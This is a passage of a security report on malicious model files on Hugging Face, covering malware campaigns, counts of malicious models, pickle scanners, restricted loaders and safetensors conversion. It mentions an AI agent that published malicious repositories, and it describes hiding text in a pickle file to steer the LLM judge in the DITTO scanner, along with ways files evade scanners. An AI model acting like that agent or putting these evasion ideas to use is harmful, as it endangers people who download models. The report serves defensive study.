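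The Hugging Face campaign fits that description, since security researchers already knew all three methods in the fake Llama model. The agent worked quickly, though. It published nine malformed repositories to test how a program would load their tokenizers. Five hours after its first attempt, it published the model without weights under a new account name. That model relied on custom code and seemed to target one system for running models. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

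### Hub pages that lead to malware

Some attacks don't depend on the weights or the template. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake Privacy Filter repository, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the repository relied on a script people had to run themselves. The Hacker News reports that further analysis uncovered six more repositories with a similar script, several named after well-known models. These repositories contained hostile code, but other criminals use Hugging Face as free web hosting.

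In late November 2026, JFrog found a campaign that offered cheats for the game Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the attackers had created at least 3,501 Spaces, web pages on Hugging Face for demonstrating AI applications. The Spaces sent visitors to GitHub and then to an outside site, which told them to run a command that installed a password stealer. The attackers also created at least 201 model repositories, some with fake descriptions and others empty.

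Aikido, another security company, found 42 Spaces that imitated the login pages of brands such as Microsoft and PayPal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. More than half had been published over a year earlier. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* reports that attackers distributed a fake Android antivirus app that fetched its malware from a Hugging Face repository. Satou's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator kept malware on the hub and stored stolen data in private datasets there.

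None of these campaigns needed anyone to load a model. Their victims never used a model file, so a checksum, signature or scan of one would not have protected them. The campaigns could still easily be included in a count of "malicious repositories", and the Roblox campaign alone has more than twice as many model repositories as the MalHug and Malspark searches found combined.

### What the counts can show

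The three searches that reported how many models they covered looked for different things:

| Search | Models covered | What it could recognise | Malicious models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | 705,991 repositories, including 133,058 empty ones | Dangerous code in pickle, Keras and TensorFlow files | 91 |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | Hostile chat templates in the first part of the file | 0 |
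| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories, including 226,310 with GGUF files | Hostile chat templates and programs hidden in GGUF files | 5 |

Dividing the last column by the number of repositories gives about 13 malicious models per 100,000 in 2024 and 0.15 in 2026. This does not show that they became 80 times rarer, because the searches looked for different things. MalHug would have missed all five models that Düzgün found, and Düzgün's total includes only GGUF models, not hostile pickle files or Python code. Hodgkinson's search read only the beginning of each file, so it could not have found a program at the end. Its result for templates is more informative. The kind of attack it was looking for was probably absent or very rare in January.

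A detector can also miss the kinds of attacks it is designed to find. Zhao and colleagues had no reliable set of known malicious models to test MalHug on, so they could not estimate how many it missed. The true number of harmful models in July 2024 was probably higher than the number among their 91, by an unknown amount.

Each search also covers only what was on the hub on certain days. The AI agent's models were gone before Düzgün's scan began, and Hugging Face had removed the fake Privacy Filter months earlier. A hub that removes hostile models quickly will look clean in such a scan even if attackers upload new ones every day. Counting malicious uploads over a year would better measure how often people attack it.

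Counts of malicious models depend on what is counted. Düzgün's scan found five, but three are copies of one file, so only three are distinct. The 13 repositories that Hugging Face disabled in the JFrog case included only two working attacks, and the rest were used for tests or for storing stolen data. JFrog's 2024 total is 100 if it includes demonstrations and 10 if it doesn't.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. Düzgün's post claims in its title that the models reached more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so fewer users may have been affected. The real number is probably much lower, because the Mir2k attack worked only on people who ran the line of code, and the timdedid attack only on those who had given an agent access to their command line. However, the total excludes anyone who downloaded the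 copy on Ollama.

Attackers can also inflate a model's popularity figures to reassure users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer believes they did this with the fake Privacy Filter. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, yet it had only one like for every 366 downloads.

Many of those who find malicious models sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise dramatic finds and dwell on the failures of free tools. ReversingLabs reported that its own commercial product had flagged the two models that Hugging Face's scanner missed, and it ended its post by inviting readers to get in touch about protection. HiddenLayer also sells AI security. This incentive doesn't make the finds false. ReversingLabs published the checksums of the hostile files, Zhao and colleagues released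 the malicious models they had collected, and Hugging Face's removal of the reported models is some confirmation. Splunk also used its own product for its search, but its published result gave customers little cause for alarm.

The evidence shows that attackers use model files, and that they have moved from pickle to other formats and to the small files that come with the weights. The evidence of how many people they have harmed is much weaker. JFrog looked for victims of the AI agent's campaign and found none, and the larger searches did not measure infections.

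### Models that change after a check

The Mir2k campaign exposed a weakness in checking a model only once, when its publisher uploads it. Between 22 and 26 November, anyone who read the chat templates would have found them normal. A scanner that also compared each file's length with the end of its last tensor could have noticed the extra bytes, but antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. After the templates changed, the models kept their names, their pages and the downloads they had gained while they looked harmless.

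A scan result therefore applies only to the version of the file that was scanned. Someone who approved the model on 24 November and let their software fetch the latest version on 27 November would have received the malicious template under an approved name. Pinning, which means requesting one exact version, would have prevented that. The earlier version already contained the trojan, but without the new template nothing in the model would have prompted the user to start it.

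Pinning would have helped less against the fake Privacy Filter. Its script fetched the next command from a public text-sharing service, so the attackers could switch malware without changing the repository. A user could have pinned the version, compared every checksum and still received a different program from the one an analyst had examined the day before.

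## How model scanners work and how often they are wrong

Most antivirus programs search each new file for byte sequences that analysts have found in known malware and that harmless files are unlikely to contain. This method works well when criminals send the same program to thousands of people, but it works badly on model files, so companies and researchers have built separate scanners for them. Those scanners also miss some attacks, and some raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

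### What antivirus software finds in a model file

A malicious pickle file gives an antivirus program little to match. The malicious part may be only the name of an ordinary Python function and a line of text to pass to it, perhaps a hundred bytes in a 4-gigabyte file. Harmless pickle files name functions too, and an attacker can change the text for every victim.

Hugging Face has for years scanned uploaded files with ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco. Cisco announced in 2025 that ClamAV could now detect dangerous content in common model files, including PyTorch's .pt files, so Hugging Face's documentation is out of date in warning that ClamAV "doesn't cover pickle exploits".

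Detection still seems patchy. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists the Hugging Face hub's verdicts on three malicious demonstration models published by other researchers. ClamAV flagged none of them. VirusTotal, which runs each file through dozens of antivirus engines, flagged one, and only 1 of its 77 engines detected it. Hugging Face's own pickle scanner flagged all three. Three files are too few to give a detection rate, but the antivirus results are what one would expect from tools that mostly look for known malware.

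### Scanners that compare imports with a list

A typical model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It finds the pickle data, collects the name of every function the file would import, and compares the names with a list.

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist. It flags files that import anything on the list and passes the rest, so it raises few false alarms. But its developers have to think of every dangerous function in every library a victim might have installed, which the security company Trail of Bits considers impossible in practice. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes how the company uploaded a test file to Hugging Face that could make a program load an attacker's model from the internet instead of the expected one. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it.

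Fickling, Trail of Bits' tool, uses an allowlist and flags every import that is not on it. The company adds an import only if it cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects, or start loading another pickle file. An allowlist fails in the opposite way to a denylist, by flagging harmless models that use unusual imports.

PickleScan, an open-source program that Hugging Face uses, has a list of safe imports and a list of dangerous ones, and it treats everything else as suspicious. According to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, a scan can find no malware, find malware, or fail. A company that accepts a file whenever PickleScan reports no malware, without checking whether the scan failed, will let through files that make the scanner fail.

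All three tools depend on import names, but the same function can be used harmlessly in one file and maliciously in another. The usual example is `getattr`, which many harmless models use. A scanner that looks only at the name has to flag every use or none.

### Scanners that examine what a file does

Another kind of scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and records what it does. ModelTracer, one such tool, logs the requests a model makes to the operating system as it loads, such as a request to start another program. Its developers ran it on 12,793 models and found 14 malicious ones, according to Pradhan and colleagues, who also note that this method takes more computing time than reading the file and requires a sandbox, because the scanner runs the attack. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their tests because they considered it unsafe to run on a local machine. A recording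 also covers only one run, so it would miss a file that does nothing until a certain date or until it is on a particular company's network.

Other scanners read the file without running it but also examine how it uses each import. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes JFrog's scanner this way, explaining that code inside a weight file is not always malicious, so the scanner analyses any code it finds before raising an alarm. MalHug, which traces data through the extracted code, is another scanner of this kind.

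DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, follows the file's instructions more closely. It starts the machine-learning framework's own loading function and intercepts the pickle data just before it reaches the pickle machine. DITTO therefore examines the same data that a user's program would run, however the publisher packaged the file.

DITTO carries out the routine instructions itself. When an instruction would import, call or alter something outside PyTorch's list of permitted functions, DITTO skips it and leaves a placeholder that records the function and the values it would have received. DITTO also records any later instruction that uses the placeholder. This produces a chain of steps for each questionable import, from the import to what the file does with it.

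It then discards the steps that contribute nothing to these chains. In one malicious model, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two. A large language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then assesses whether the remaining steps only rebuild a model. The malicious file passed a string of code to a Python function that runs text as code, and the language model classed the file as likely malicious. The verdict could have been different if the file had used the same function for something routine.

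*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a scanner that counts how often each kind of instruction appears in a pickle file and gives the counts to a classifier trained on harmless and malicious examples. The scanner needs no list of functions, but its accuracy depends on whether future attacks resemble the examples.

### Hugging Face's scanners and labels

Hugging Face now shows results from five scanners on its file pages. It runs ClamAV and PickleScan itself, and outside companies provide JFrog's scanner, Protect AI's Guardian and VirusTotal, which was added in October 2025. Guardian covers Keras files as well as pickle, according to Hugging Face's documentation on the scanner. VirusTotal (2025) also announced that it was adding model scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, to its own engines, so the five results are less independent than they appear.

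Scanning starts each time someone changes a repository. If any file is flagged as unsafe, the hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. The warning does not prevent a download, as the malicious weight files that Ali reported in May 2026 showed. A missing result is harder to interpret. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the scan may not have started, may still be running, or may have ended in an error.

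For pickle files, the labels "safe", "caution" and "unsafe" come from PickleScan's lists. A file is "safe" if every import the scanner finds is on the safe list, and "unsafe" if at least one is on the dangerous list. "Caution" probably means that the file imports something on neither list, which matches PickleScan's middle category. Hugging Face maintains the lists on a best-effort basis and does not audit Python packages. A file can therefore be labelled "safe" without anyone having examined the model.

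JFrog warns its customers in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and fails to mark some malicious ones. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but academic measurements strongly support its claim about false alarms.

### The labels on popular files

To find out how people use pickle now, Qin and colleagues collected all 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. In these they found 10,125 files with any of 13 extensions that may indicate pickle data, such as .pt, .bin and .pkl.

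Hugging Face had pickle scanning results for 8,859 of these files. The team checked the other 1,266 and confirmed that 685 used pickle, bringing the total to 9,544 pickle files in 929 repositories, the 9.3% mentioned earlier. Their publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular one has 7.2 million downloads a month.

| Hugging Face's result | Pickle files | Share of all 9,544 |
|---|---|---|
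| Safe | 5,840 | 61.2% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31.4% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7.2% |

The researchers then read the pickle instructions in all 21 files labelled "unsafe" and found that none was malicious. Most came from people who had adapted YOLO, a widely used family of models that detect objects in images. These files use `getattr` to fetch part of the model while rebuilding it. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling also flagged all 21.

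Among popular recent pickle files, every "unsafe" label on the hub was a false alarm. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of "unsafe" labels across the whole hub are wrong. The label still has value, and it was correct for the model that Ali reported. Hugging Face removes malicious models once it learns of them, and few people keep downloading a model with a visible warning unless they already know and trust it. Among popular files, the ones labelled "unsafe" will therefore be mostly false alarms.

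Qin and colleagues did not inspect the 5,840 files labelled "safe" or the 2,998 labelled "caution", so their survey does not show how many malicious files the hub's scanner had passed. They did inspect the 685 files with no result and found no malicious behaviour in them.

### Testing four scanners on the same files

Qin and colleagues used some of these files to build a test collection called PickleBench. Pradhan and colleagues gave the same name to a separate benchmark, but all the results below come from the Qin collection. It contains 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The harmless files are the 685 without a hub result, the 21 labelled "unsafe", and 253 from the test set for PickleBall, a restricted loader. Of the malicious files, 83 also come from that test set, and the team built the other nine.

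The researchers had already run the three existing scanners on the first two groups, 706 harmless files in total. PickleScan flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. That rate is slightly inflated, since 21 of the files were chosen because Hugging Face's copy of PickleScan had flagged them. Without those, it flagged 156 of 685, or 22.8%.

Even that is far above the 0.2% of popular files that the hub labels "unsafe", probably because Qin and colleagues counted any unrecognised import as an alarm. They credit PickleScan with detecting two test attacks that it flagged only for unrecognised imports. On the hub, such files would normally get a "caution" label. If "caution" counts as an alarm, Hugging Face flags 34% of the pickle files for which it has a result.

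On the full collection, the four scanners performed as follows. The error rates count only files that the scanner managed to analyse.

| Scanner | Method | Files analysed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed | F1 score | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
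| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | Analysis of context | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. With precision P and recall R, the score is 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high. ModelScan's rates imply that it flagged 76 of the 83 malicious files it analysed, a recall of 92%, along with about 37 harmless ones, a precision of 67%. Its F1 score is therefore 0.776.

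The calculation leaves out files a scanner could not analyse. ModelScan gave no verdict on 218 of the 1,051 files, nine of them malicious. If those nine count as misses, its score drops to about 0.74. A company would also have to decide what to do with the 209 harmless files that got no verdict, which might take as much work as dealing with false alarms.

DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of about seven harmless ones per run over three runs. The collection favours DITTO slightly, because the researchers added nine malicious files built around weaknesses in existing scanners that they had designed DITTO to avoid. However, five of the seven malicious files that ModelScan missed were from the older set. The nine added files also don't affect the false-positive rates, where DITTO has by far its biggest lead over PickleScan and Fickling.

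A more serious concern is that DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model that gives its verdict. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, in place of DeepSeek, DITTO passed 24 of the 92 malicious files as safe. These were demonstrations that ran a command only to print a message, which the smaller model apparently classified as harmless. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no errors.

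Over three runs, DITTO produced 20 false alarms with its default language model. In seven of them, the model reasoned that the file was harmless but then returned the opposite verdict. In the other 13, the recorded steps did not contain enough information to tell whether the file was malicious, so the model flagged it as a precaution.

An attacker could also use text in a pickle file to tell the language model to treat what follows as normal. Qin and colleagues tried this once, hiding an attack among more than 800 recorded steps, and DITTO still detected it. But one attempt by the tool's own developers is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. Companies with confidential models may also object that DITTO, by default, sends the relevant steps to an outside service.

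Ohayon and colleagues (2026) ran ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal on 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. The scanners' F1 scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.63, against 0.90 for the researchers' own classifier. The classifier's score fell to 0.81 on the PickleBall test set, so some of its advantage came from being tested on the kind of files it was trained on. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026) tested whether a company could rely on one scanner to decide which models enter its internal collection. Some scanners flagged too many harmless models and others missed altered models in particular formats, so Nice judged a single pass-or-fail tool too brittle.

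All these tests used pickle files, so they don't show how well any scanner would detect hostile chat templates, such as those in the Malspark case, or hostile Python code in a repository.

### Two opposite results for Fickling

Qin and colleagues measured a 99.5% false-positive rate for Fickling, even though Trail of Bits had reported in 2025 that the tool correctly passed 99% of harmless files.

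Trail of Bits collected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories, listed their imports, and added the harmless ones to the allowlist of its scanner, Fickling. It then tested the list on clean files from public repositories and on malicious files made by inserting hostile instructions into the clean ones. Fickling caught every malicious file.

The two teams probably tested different settings. The PyPI page *Fickling* describes a machine learning setting, enabled with one line of code, that checks each import against the allowlist while a model loads. It also describes a generic safety check that can assess any pickle file without loading it.

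Qin and colleagues describe the allowlist they tested as permitting only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`. This can't be the machine-learning list, because Trail of Bits built that list to include the imports that ordinary models need. It does resemble the generic check, which includes a test for imports from outside Python's standard library, according to OSV's vulnerability record *PYSEC-2026-1372*. Nearly every PyTorch model would fail that test, because rebuilding a tensor requires a PyTorch function. Use of the generic check would explain a rate close to 100%, but this is an inference, because Qin and colleagues do not name the setting they used.

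The test files also differ, though this probably matters less. The clean files in the Trail of Bits test came from the same hub as the files used to build its allowlist, and most popular models share the same few imports. The Qin collection deliberately includes difficult cases. The YOLO models would probably trigger an alarm even in the machine-learning setting, because `getattr` reads an object's attributes, which violates one of Trail of Bits' conditions.

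Fickling's false-positive rate on a varied collection therefore lies somewhere between 1% and 99.5%, and neither team measured it. Anyone using Fickling on models should choose the machine-learning setting and test it on their own files before relying on either figure. The perfect detection rate should also be treated with some caution, because Trail of Bits made the malicious files itself with techniques it already knew.

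### False alarms when malicious files are rare

Suppose a company screens all 9,544 pickle files in the Qin survey. Almost all of them are harmless, so the number of false alarms is roughly 9,544 times the false-positive rate. PickleScan, with a rate of 25.1%, would raise about 2,400 false alarms, and DITTO, with a rate of 0.7%, would raise about 67.

To estimate how many alerts would be real attacks, the company needs the share of files that are malicious, known as the base rate. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models in roughly 573,000 non-empty repositories, or about one in 6,300. That figure is for repositories, not files, and covers obscure models as well as popular ones, but it roughly suggests one or two malicious files among the 9,544. If there are two and both scanners catch them, one in every 1,200 PickleScan alerts would be a real attack, compared with two in 69, or about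 3%, for DITTO.

DITTO's precision on PickleBench was 93%. Both calculations use the same scanner and error rates, but one in 11 files on PickleBench is malicious, compared with perhaps one in 5,000 in the survey. The benchmark needs that many malicious files to measure detection, but the resulting F1 scores make every scanner look more precise than it would be in practice.

If an analyst needs ten minutes to examine each alert, 2,400 alerts take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, while 67 take about 11 hours. DITTO is about 20 times slower than PickleScan and would need about 11 hours to scan the 9,544 files one after another, compared with just over half an hour for PickleScan. The extra computing time is small compared with the more than nine weeks of analyst time saved.

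In practice, hardly anyone would examine 2,400 alerts. People would stop reading the warnings or add exceptions until the warnings stopped. JFrog made this common argument in March 2025, when it announced its partnership with Hugging Face and claimed that its scanner had reduced false positives by 96%. That figure is the company's own.

False alarms also affect the publishers of harmless models. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a user asked how to report a mistake after the hub put an unsafe warning on models from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency response centre, including one that estimates the severity of software vulnerabilities. The person who replied didn't know of a formal procedure and pointed to the documentation page that invites people to email Hugging Face.

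### Why scanners miss malicious files

Some misses happen because the scanner and the framework unpack a file differently, so the scanner never reaches the pickle data. Qin and colleagues made seven files that popular loading functions open, none of which ModelScan, PickleScan or Fickling could analyse. The nullifAI models exploited a similar difference. A ReversingLabs researcher explained in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* that PickleScan checked whether a file was valid before scanning it, whereas Python runs the instructions as it reads them. DITTO avoids the problem by using the framework's own loader, but the user has to know which loader that is. By default, DITTO infers the loader from the file extension, and the result may be wrong.

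Other misses come from gaps in the lists. According to vulnerability records collected by releasealert.dev, PickleScan's list of dangerous functions was incomplete before version 0.0.33, and versions up to 0.0.30 compared module names so literally that part of a forbidden module could get through. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-9m3x-qqw2-h32h* (February 2026) describes another case, in which simple disguise hid a function call that should have raised an alarm. The developer fixed these flaws, but each fix covers only the names or disguises that somebody has already reported. Fickling's generic check had gaps too. The vulnerability record that mentions its test for outside imports also lists several powerful modules in Python's standard library that the check did not treat as dangerous.

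Programming errors can also disable a well-designed check. OSV's *CVE-2026-14535* (2026) describes such an error in Fickling up to version 0.1.11. The generic check was supposed to compare each import first with a list of dangerous modules and then with the machine-learning allowlist. But the first stage marked every import as already reported, even those it had passed, and the second stage skipped marked imports, so the allowlist never took effect. As a result, Fickling could rate a malicious file as likely safe and load it. This error made Fickling more lenient, so it can't have caused the false alarms in the Qin tests.

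Scanners can also fail to track the effects of earlier instructions, such as a change to Python's registry of numbered functions. Qin and colleagues built two harmless test files that make such a change and then request a function by its number. ModelScan analysed both and passed them. Fickling crashed on both. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it did not recognise the import that gave access to the registry. It never identified the function the files would call.

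*PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that existing scanners failed to identify known malicious models. In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues reported new attacks that got past ten scanners and four model hubs. The most effective of these attacks evaded scanners 63% of the time.

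## Ways to load a model without running its code

A scanner has to recognise an attack before the user opens the file. Recognising the attack matters much less if the program that opens the file cannot carry out an attacker's instructions. Users can open pickle files with a restricted loader or convert the weights to safetensors, though each method also excludes some harmless models.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

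In late 2022, PyTorch 1.13 added a loading option named `weights_only`. With it on, PyTorch reads the file with its own version of Python's pickle machine, which imports nothing as it reads. The original change, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, lists what a file could create: basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, plus PyTorch's own tensors, parameters and blocks of storage. These types are enough for a state dict, a table that pairs each tensor's name with its values.

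When a file refers to a function or class, the loader looks up the name in its list. If the name is missing, loading stops with an error that includes the name. The harmless six-instruction file described earlier, which imports Python's length function, would fail at its first instruction.

The option was off by default for about two years. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that this would change, and turned the option on by default in version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement that the developer mikaylagawarecki posted on PyTorch's forum, cited the ByteDance intern who had planted attack code in checkpoints, the saved states of a training run, as a recent example of the danger. The developer also warned that some existing programs would break, because files that contain a whole model object instead of a state dict would no longer load, and arrays from NumPy, a common numerical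 library, would need explicit permission.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed something outside the default list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

A user who gets the error can turn the restriction off or add the missing name to the list. PyTorch recommends either step only for people who trust the file's source. Adding a name is the narrower choice, but any file the program loads afterwards can also use that function. For old files that contain a whole model object, PyTorch recommends turning the restriction off.

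Library developers sometimes turn off PyTorch's restricted loading for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading function because its models need classes outside PyTorch's allowed list, so its users never see the error that PyTorch would otherwise raise. PyTorch has an environment setting that forces the restriction on for every call, but none of the 18 flair models that Kellas and colleagues tested would load that way.

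### Flaws in the restricted loader

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with weights_only on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10. The fix appears to have included a change that stops weights_only mode from passing files to the loader for TorchScript, another PyTorch format. Version 2.6 contained the fix and was the first to turn weights_only on by default, so the flaw mainly affected careful users who had turned it on themselves.

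One PyTorch user who could not upgrade from version 2.1.2 tried to copy ten changes from version 2.6 by hand and got a series of test errors. The reply in the developer forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* was that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which nobody should generally do. That is sound advice, but people who follow it have much less need for a restricted loader.

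OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another flaw, published in January 2026 with a severity of 8.8. The loader did not properly check some pickle instructions or the description of the stored data, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly take control of the program, much like the GGUF flaws. This time the default setting was vulnerable. Version 2.10 fixed it, but in June 2026 Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, based on versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable.

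The restriction also doesn't cover every PyTorch file. Models saved in the newer .pt2 format have a separate loading function, which had no setting to enforce safe loading in version 2.10. ez-lbz (2026) explains in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* that a .pt2 file's configuration can select ordinary pickle, or the file can cause an error that makes the loader fall back to it. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026), last revised in May, the project had not yet responded to the report.

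PyTorch 2.10 and later include the fixes for both weights_only flaws, but the setting may not protect other loading functions. PyTorch still warns that a file may exhaust the machine's resources, that memory corruption might remain possible, and that an unusual but permitted tensor can cause problems in the code that uses it next. Version 2.14, released in September 2026, also made the restriction available for Python objects that machines exchange while training a model together (PyTorch, 2026).

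### PickleBall's list for each library

PyTorch applies the same short default list of allowed classes and functions to every model. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, derives a longer list for each library from the library's source code. It starts with the class of model the user expects to load, such as a text tagger. It then adds the classes of the objects the tagger contains, the classes of the objects those contain, and so on until it finds no new ones. If a class has its own function for rebuilding saved objects, PickleBall adds that function too.

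PickleBall produces two lists, one of names a file may import and a much shorter one of functions it may call. For the current YOLO library, it permitted 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. A class on the import list can still be part of the model, but a hostile file can call only the functions on the shorter list.

Python code often doesn't state an object's type, so PickleBall's lists of allowed imports have gaps. When a file imports something that isn't listed, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if the model later tries to use the placeholder. This lets many harmless models load even though they contain leftover training records that are never used again.

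Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. It blocked every malicious model and loaded 201 of the harmless ones, all with the same results as the ordinary loader. Deriving a list took a median of 14 seconds, and loading took a median of 1.75% longer. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones.

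| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall's whole advantage came from four libraries for which PyTorch's loader rejected every model. It did slightly worse on MeloTTS, where two models opened another pickle file while running. The overall rate of 79.8% therefore depends heavily on the mix of models, and it would have been much higher with fewer YOLO models in the sample.

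Of the 51 models that PickleBall refused to load, 44 are YOLO object detectors. Kellas and colleagues attribute these refusals to inconsistent names. For example, PickleBall's list of allowed names might contain `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while the model file calls the same class `models.common.Conv`, and the loader treats these as different names. Qin and colleagues instead attribute the refusals to the models' use of custom or potentially harmful functions such as `getattr`.

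The two explanations would need different fixes. The loader could probably be changed to treat two names for one class as equal without much loss of safety, but a general permission for `getattr` would also help attackers. Kellas and colleagues investigated the failures of their own tool, so their account is the better evidence, though both causes may be at work. Either way, the YOLOv11 models imported 63 different functions and classes between them, compared with three to five for each of the 12 libraries whose models PyTorch's loader accepted. The YOLOv11 files appear to contain whole model objects, not just tables of weights.

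PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models it was tested on, but scanners had already found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and none was designed to defeat PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that does harm by combining permitted functions, but they don't rule one out. They had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly, and each library's list of permitted functions must be regenerated when the library changes. Ohayon and colleagues consider a separate policy for every library too cumbersome for most users.

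### Converting the example model to safetensors

Suppose the company in the earlier example saved its four weight files in PyTorch's pickle-based format. To convert them, a program reads the tensors from each file and writes them to a safetensors file. Each tensor keeps the same name, shape, number type and values, and the new files still total about 16 gigabytes.

Converting to safetensors discards any Python objects in the old files, along with saved training settings. The company's model loses nothing important, because its configuration and Python file describe how to arrange the weights. A model saved as one complete object is harder to convert, because someone has to supply the code for its structure separately. Safetensors is not self-contained, the term Digregorio and colleagues use for a format that holds everything needed to restore the model.

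Conversion can also lose the fact that two names refer to the same tensor. Many language models use one table both to read tokens and to predict the next one. In the example model, a table with 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns would take up about 1 gigabyte. PyTorch saves it once under two names, but safetensors does not allow tensors to overlap. In GeneNetwork's mirror of Hugging Face's hub library, the saving function drops one of the names, by default the first in alphabetical order. The program that loads the model must then know that both names refer to one table, or part of the model will be missing.

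The company that made the files is the best choice to convert them, since it can publish the new ones under its own name. If it hasn't, a user can convert a private copy. But converting a pickle file involves loading it, which will trigger any attack that runs on loading unless something stops it. The user should try the weights-only loader first, on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or access keys. If the file needs the unrestricted loader, the isolation is essential.

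Isolation protects the machine, but hostile code could still change the weights as the converter writes them. A dishonest person running a conversion service could do the same. The result would still be a valid safetensors file, because the format's rules cover the layout of the data, not whether the numbers match the original. Anyone who downloads a converted copy is trusting whoever converted it as well as the original publisher.

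Conversion to safetensors is easy to check because, unlike quantization, it doesn't have to change the numbers. A second person can open the old files with a restricted loader and compare every tensor with its converted counterpart. The values should match exactly, although the file checksums will not.

Publishers often keep the pickle files after conversion so that older software can still load the model. Kellas and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 still includes a pickle copy. The converted files don't protect a user who picks the pickle copy by mistake, or whose program loads it by default.

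### Python files and chat templates after conversion

Conversion replaces only four of the eight files in the company's repository. The Python file has to stay because it defines the model's custom layer, and the chat template has to stay because it defines the conversation format. A separate engine processes the template, so restricting the program that loads the weights does not affect it. The malicious GGUF models of November 2026 combined a data-only weight format with a hostile template.

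A user can leave trust_remote_code off, but the example model then won't load until the library's developers add the new layer to their own code. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators, that let a repository run its own Python code even with the setting off. Diffusers downloaded a model in two requests and checked for custom code only during the first. In one variant, an attacker could change the repository's configuration between the requests. The developers fixed all three flaws in version 0.38.0, released in May 2026.

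Even the metadata that describes a model can be used to run code on loading. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* describes flaws that Palo Alto Networks found in libraries from Nvidia, Salesforce and Apple. The libraries used a model's metadata to decide which Python classes to create, so an attacker could write code into the metadata and have it run. The three companies had fixed the flaws by the end of July 2025, and Palo Alto Networks had seen no attacks exploiting them as of December.

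### The argument over retiring pickle

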